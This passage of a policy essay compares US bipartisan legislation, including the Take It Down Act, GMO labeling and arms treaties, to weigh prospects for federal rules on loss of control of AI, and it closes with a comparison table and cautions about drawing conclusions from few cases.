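The Take It Down Act of 2025 passed more easily. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar wrote the bill, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it without objection, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Trump signed it in May 2025, and the removal rule took effect a year later.

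Cruz and Klobuchar had several advantages in passing the Take It Down Act. Teenage victims described what had happened to them, and hardly anyone wanted to defend the people who made the images. Melania Trump campaigned for the bill. Meta, Google and other large companies supported it, since removing a picture costs them little. Digital rights groups warned that people could abuse the 48-hour removal rule to take down lawful posts, but they persuaded almost nobody in Congress. The bill also addressed a narrow harm, so members did not have to agree on how to regulate AI or social media in general.

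### Doubts about modified food

Many Americans distrust genetically modified food, but they have never divided over it by party. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats said genetically modified food was worse for health than other food. Administrations of both parties had approved modified crops since the 1990s, and farm states elected politicians of both parties who defended them. Voters therefore heard no clear message that one party supported the technology and the other opposed it.

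Shoppers could also avoid modified food without a new law, by buying organic products or those with a private "non-GMO" label, so winning a party's support was less urgent. Nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that someone else builds, so worried voters have more reason to look for a politician who will act.

Agreement among voters did not produce strict rules on genetically modified food. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels, and food companies asked Congress to override it. Congress did so in 2016 with votes from both parties, and President Obama signed a national labeling law that let companies use a scannable code instead of words on the package. The industry had to accept labels but avoided having to follow different laws in different states, which technology companies also want to avoid for AI.

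### Comparing the cases

| Case | Visible harm | Available substitute | Industry position | President's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty, 1987–88 | Yes: the ozone hole | In development | DuPont in favour from 1986 | Reagan in favour | Approved 83 to 0 |
| Nuclear freeze, 1982–83 | Feared, but no nuclear attack since 1945 | Existing weapons | Arms makers gained from the buildup | Reagan against | Passed the House, failed in the Senate |
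| Missile treaty, 1987–88 | As for the freeze | Other nuclear weapons | Little public role | Reagan in favour | Approved 93 to 5 |
| Antitrust bills, 2021–22 | Mostly hard to see | Smaller competitors | Largest companies against | Biden in favour | Main bills failed |
| Kids Online Safety Act, 2024–26 | Yes: harm to children | Safer design | Divided | Biden in favour; Trump willing to trade for it | Each house passed its own version, but no law |
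| TikTok law, 2024–26 | Mostly potential | A new owner, or other apps | TikTok against | Biden in favour; Trump delayed it | Law, then a late sale |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Yes: identifiable victims | Not needed | Large platforms in favour | Trump in favour | Law |
| Modified food labels, 2016 | Disputed | Organic and other unmodified food | In favour of weak national rules | Obama signed | Weak national label |
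| Loss of control of AI, late 2026 | Partly: the Hugging Face break-in | None for the most capable systems | Divided | Trump against binding rules | No federal law |

The table's eight cases besides AI are too few to show which of these four features matters most. Even if each feature had only two values, they could combine in 16 ways. The same president sent the ozone and missile treaties to the same Senate within three months, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Anyone who chooses cases after learning how they ended can easily pick those that fit a theory, and would probably overlook bills with sponsors from both parties that died in committee.

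These cases are mainly useful for disproving simple rules. Polling support of 72% wasn't enough to enact the freeze, and 91 Senate votes weren't enough to enact the Kids Online Safety Act. A better test would take every technology bill with, say, at least ten sponsors from each party, record the industry's and the president's positions when members introduced it, and then see which bills passed. The timing matters most for the president's position, because presidents often endorse bills that are going to pass anyway.
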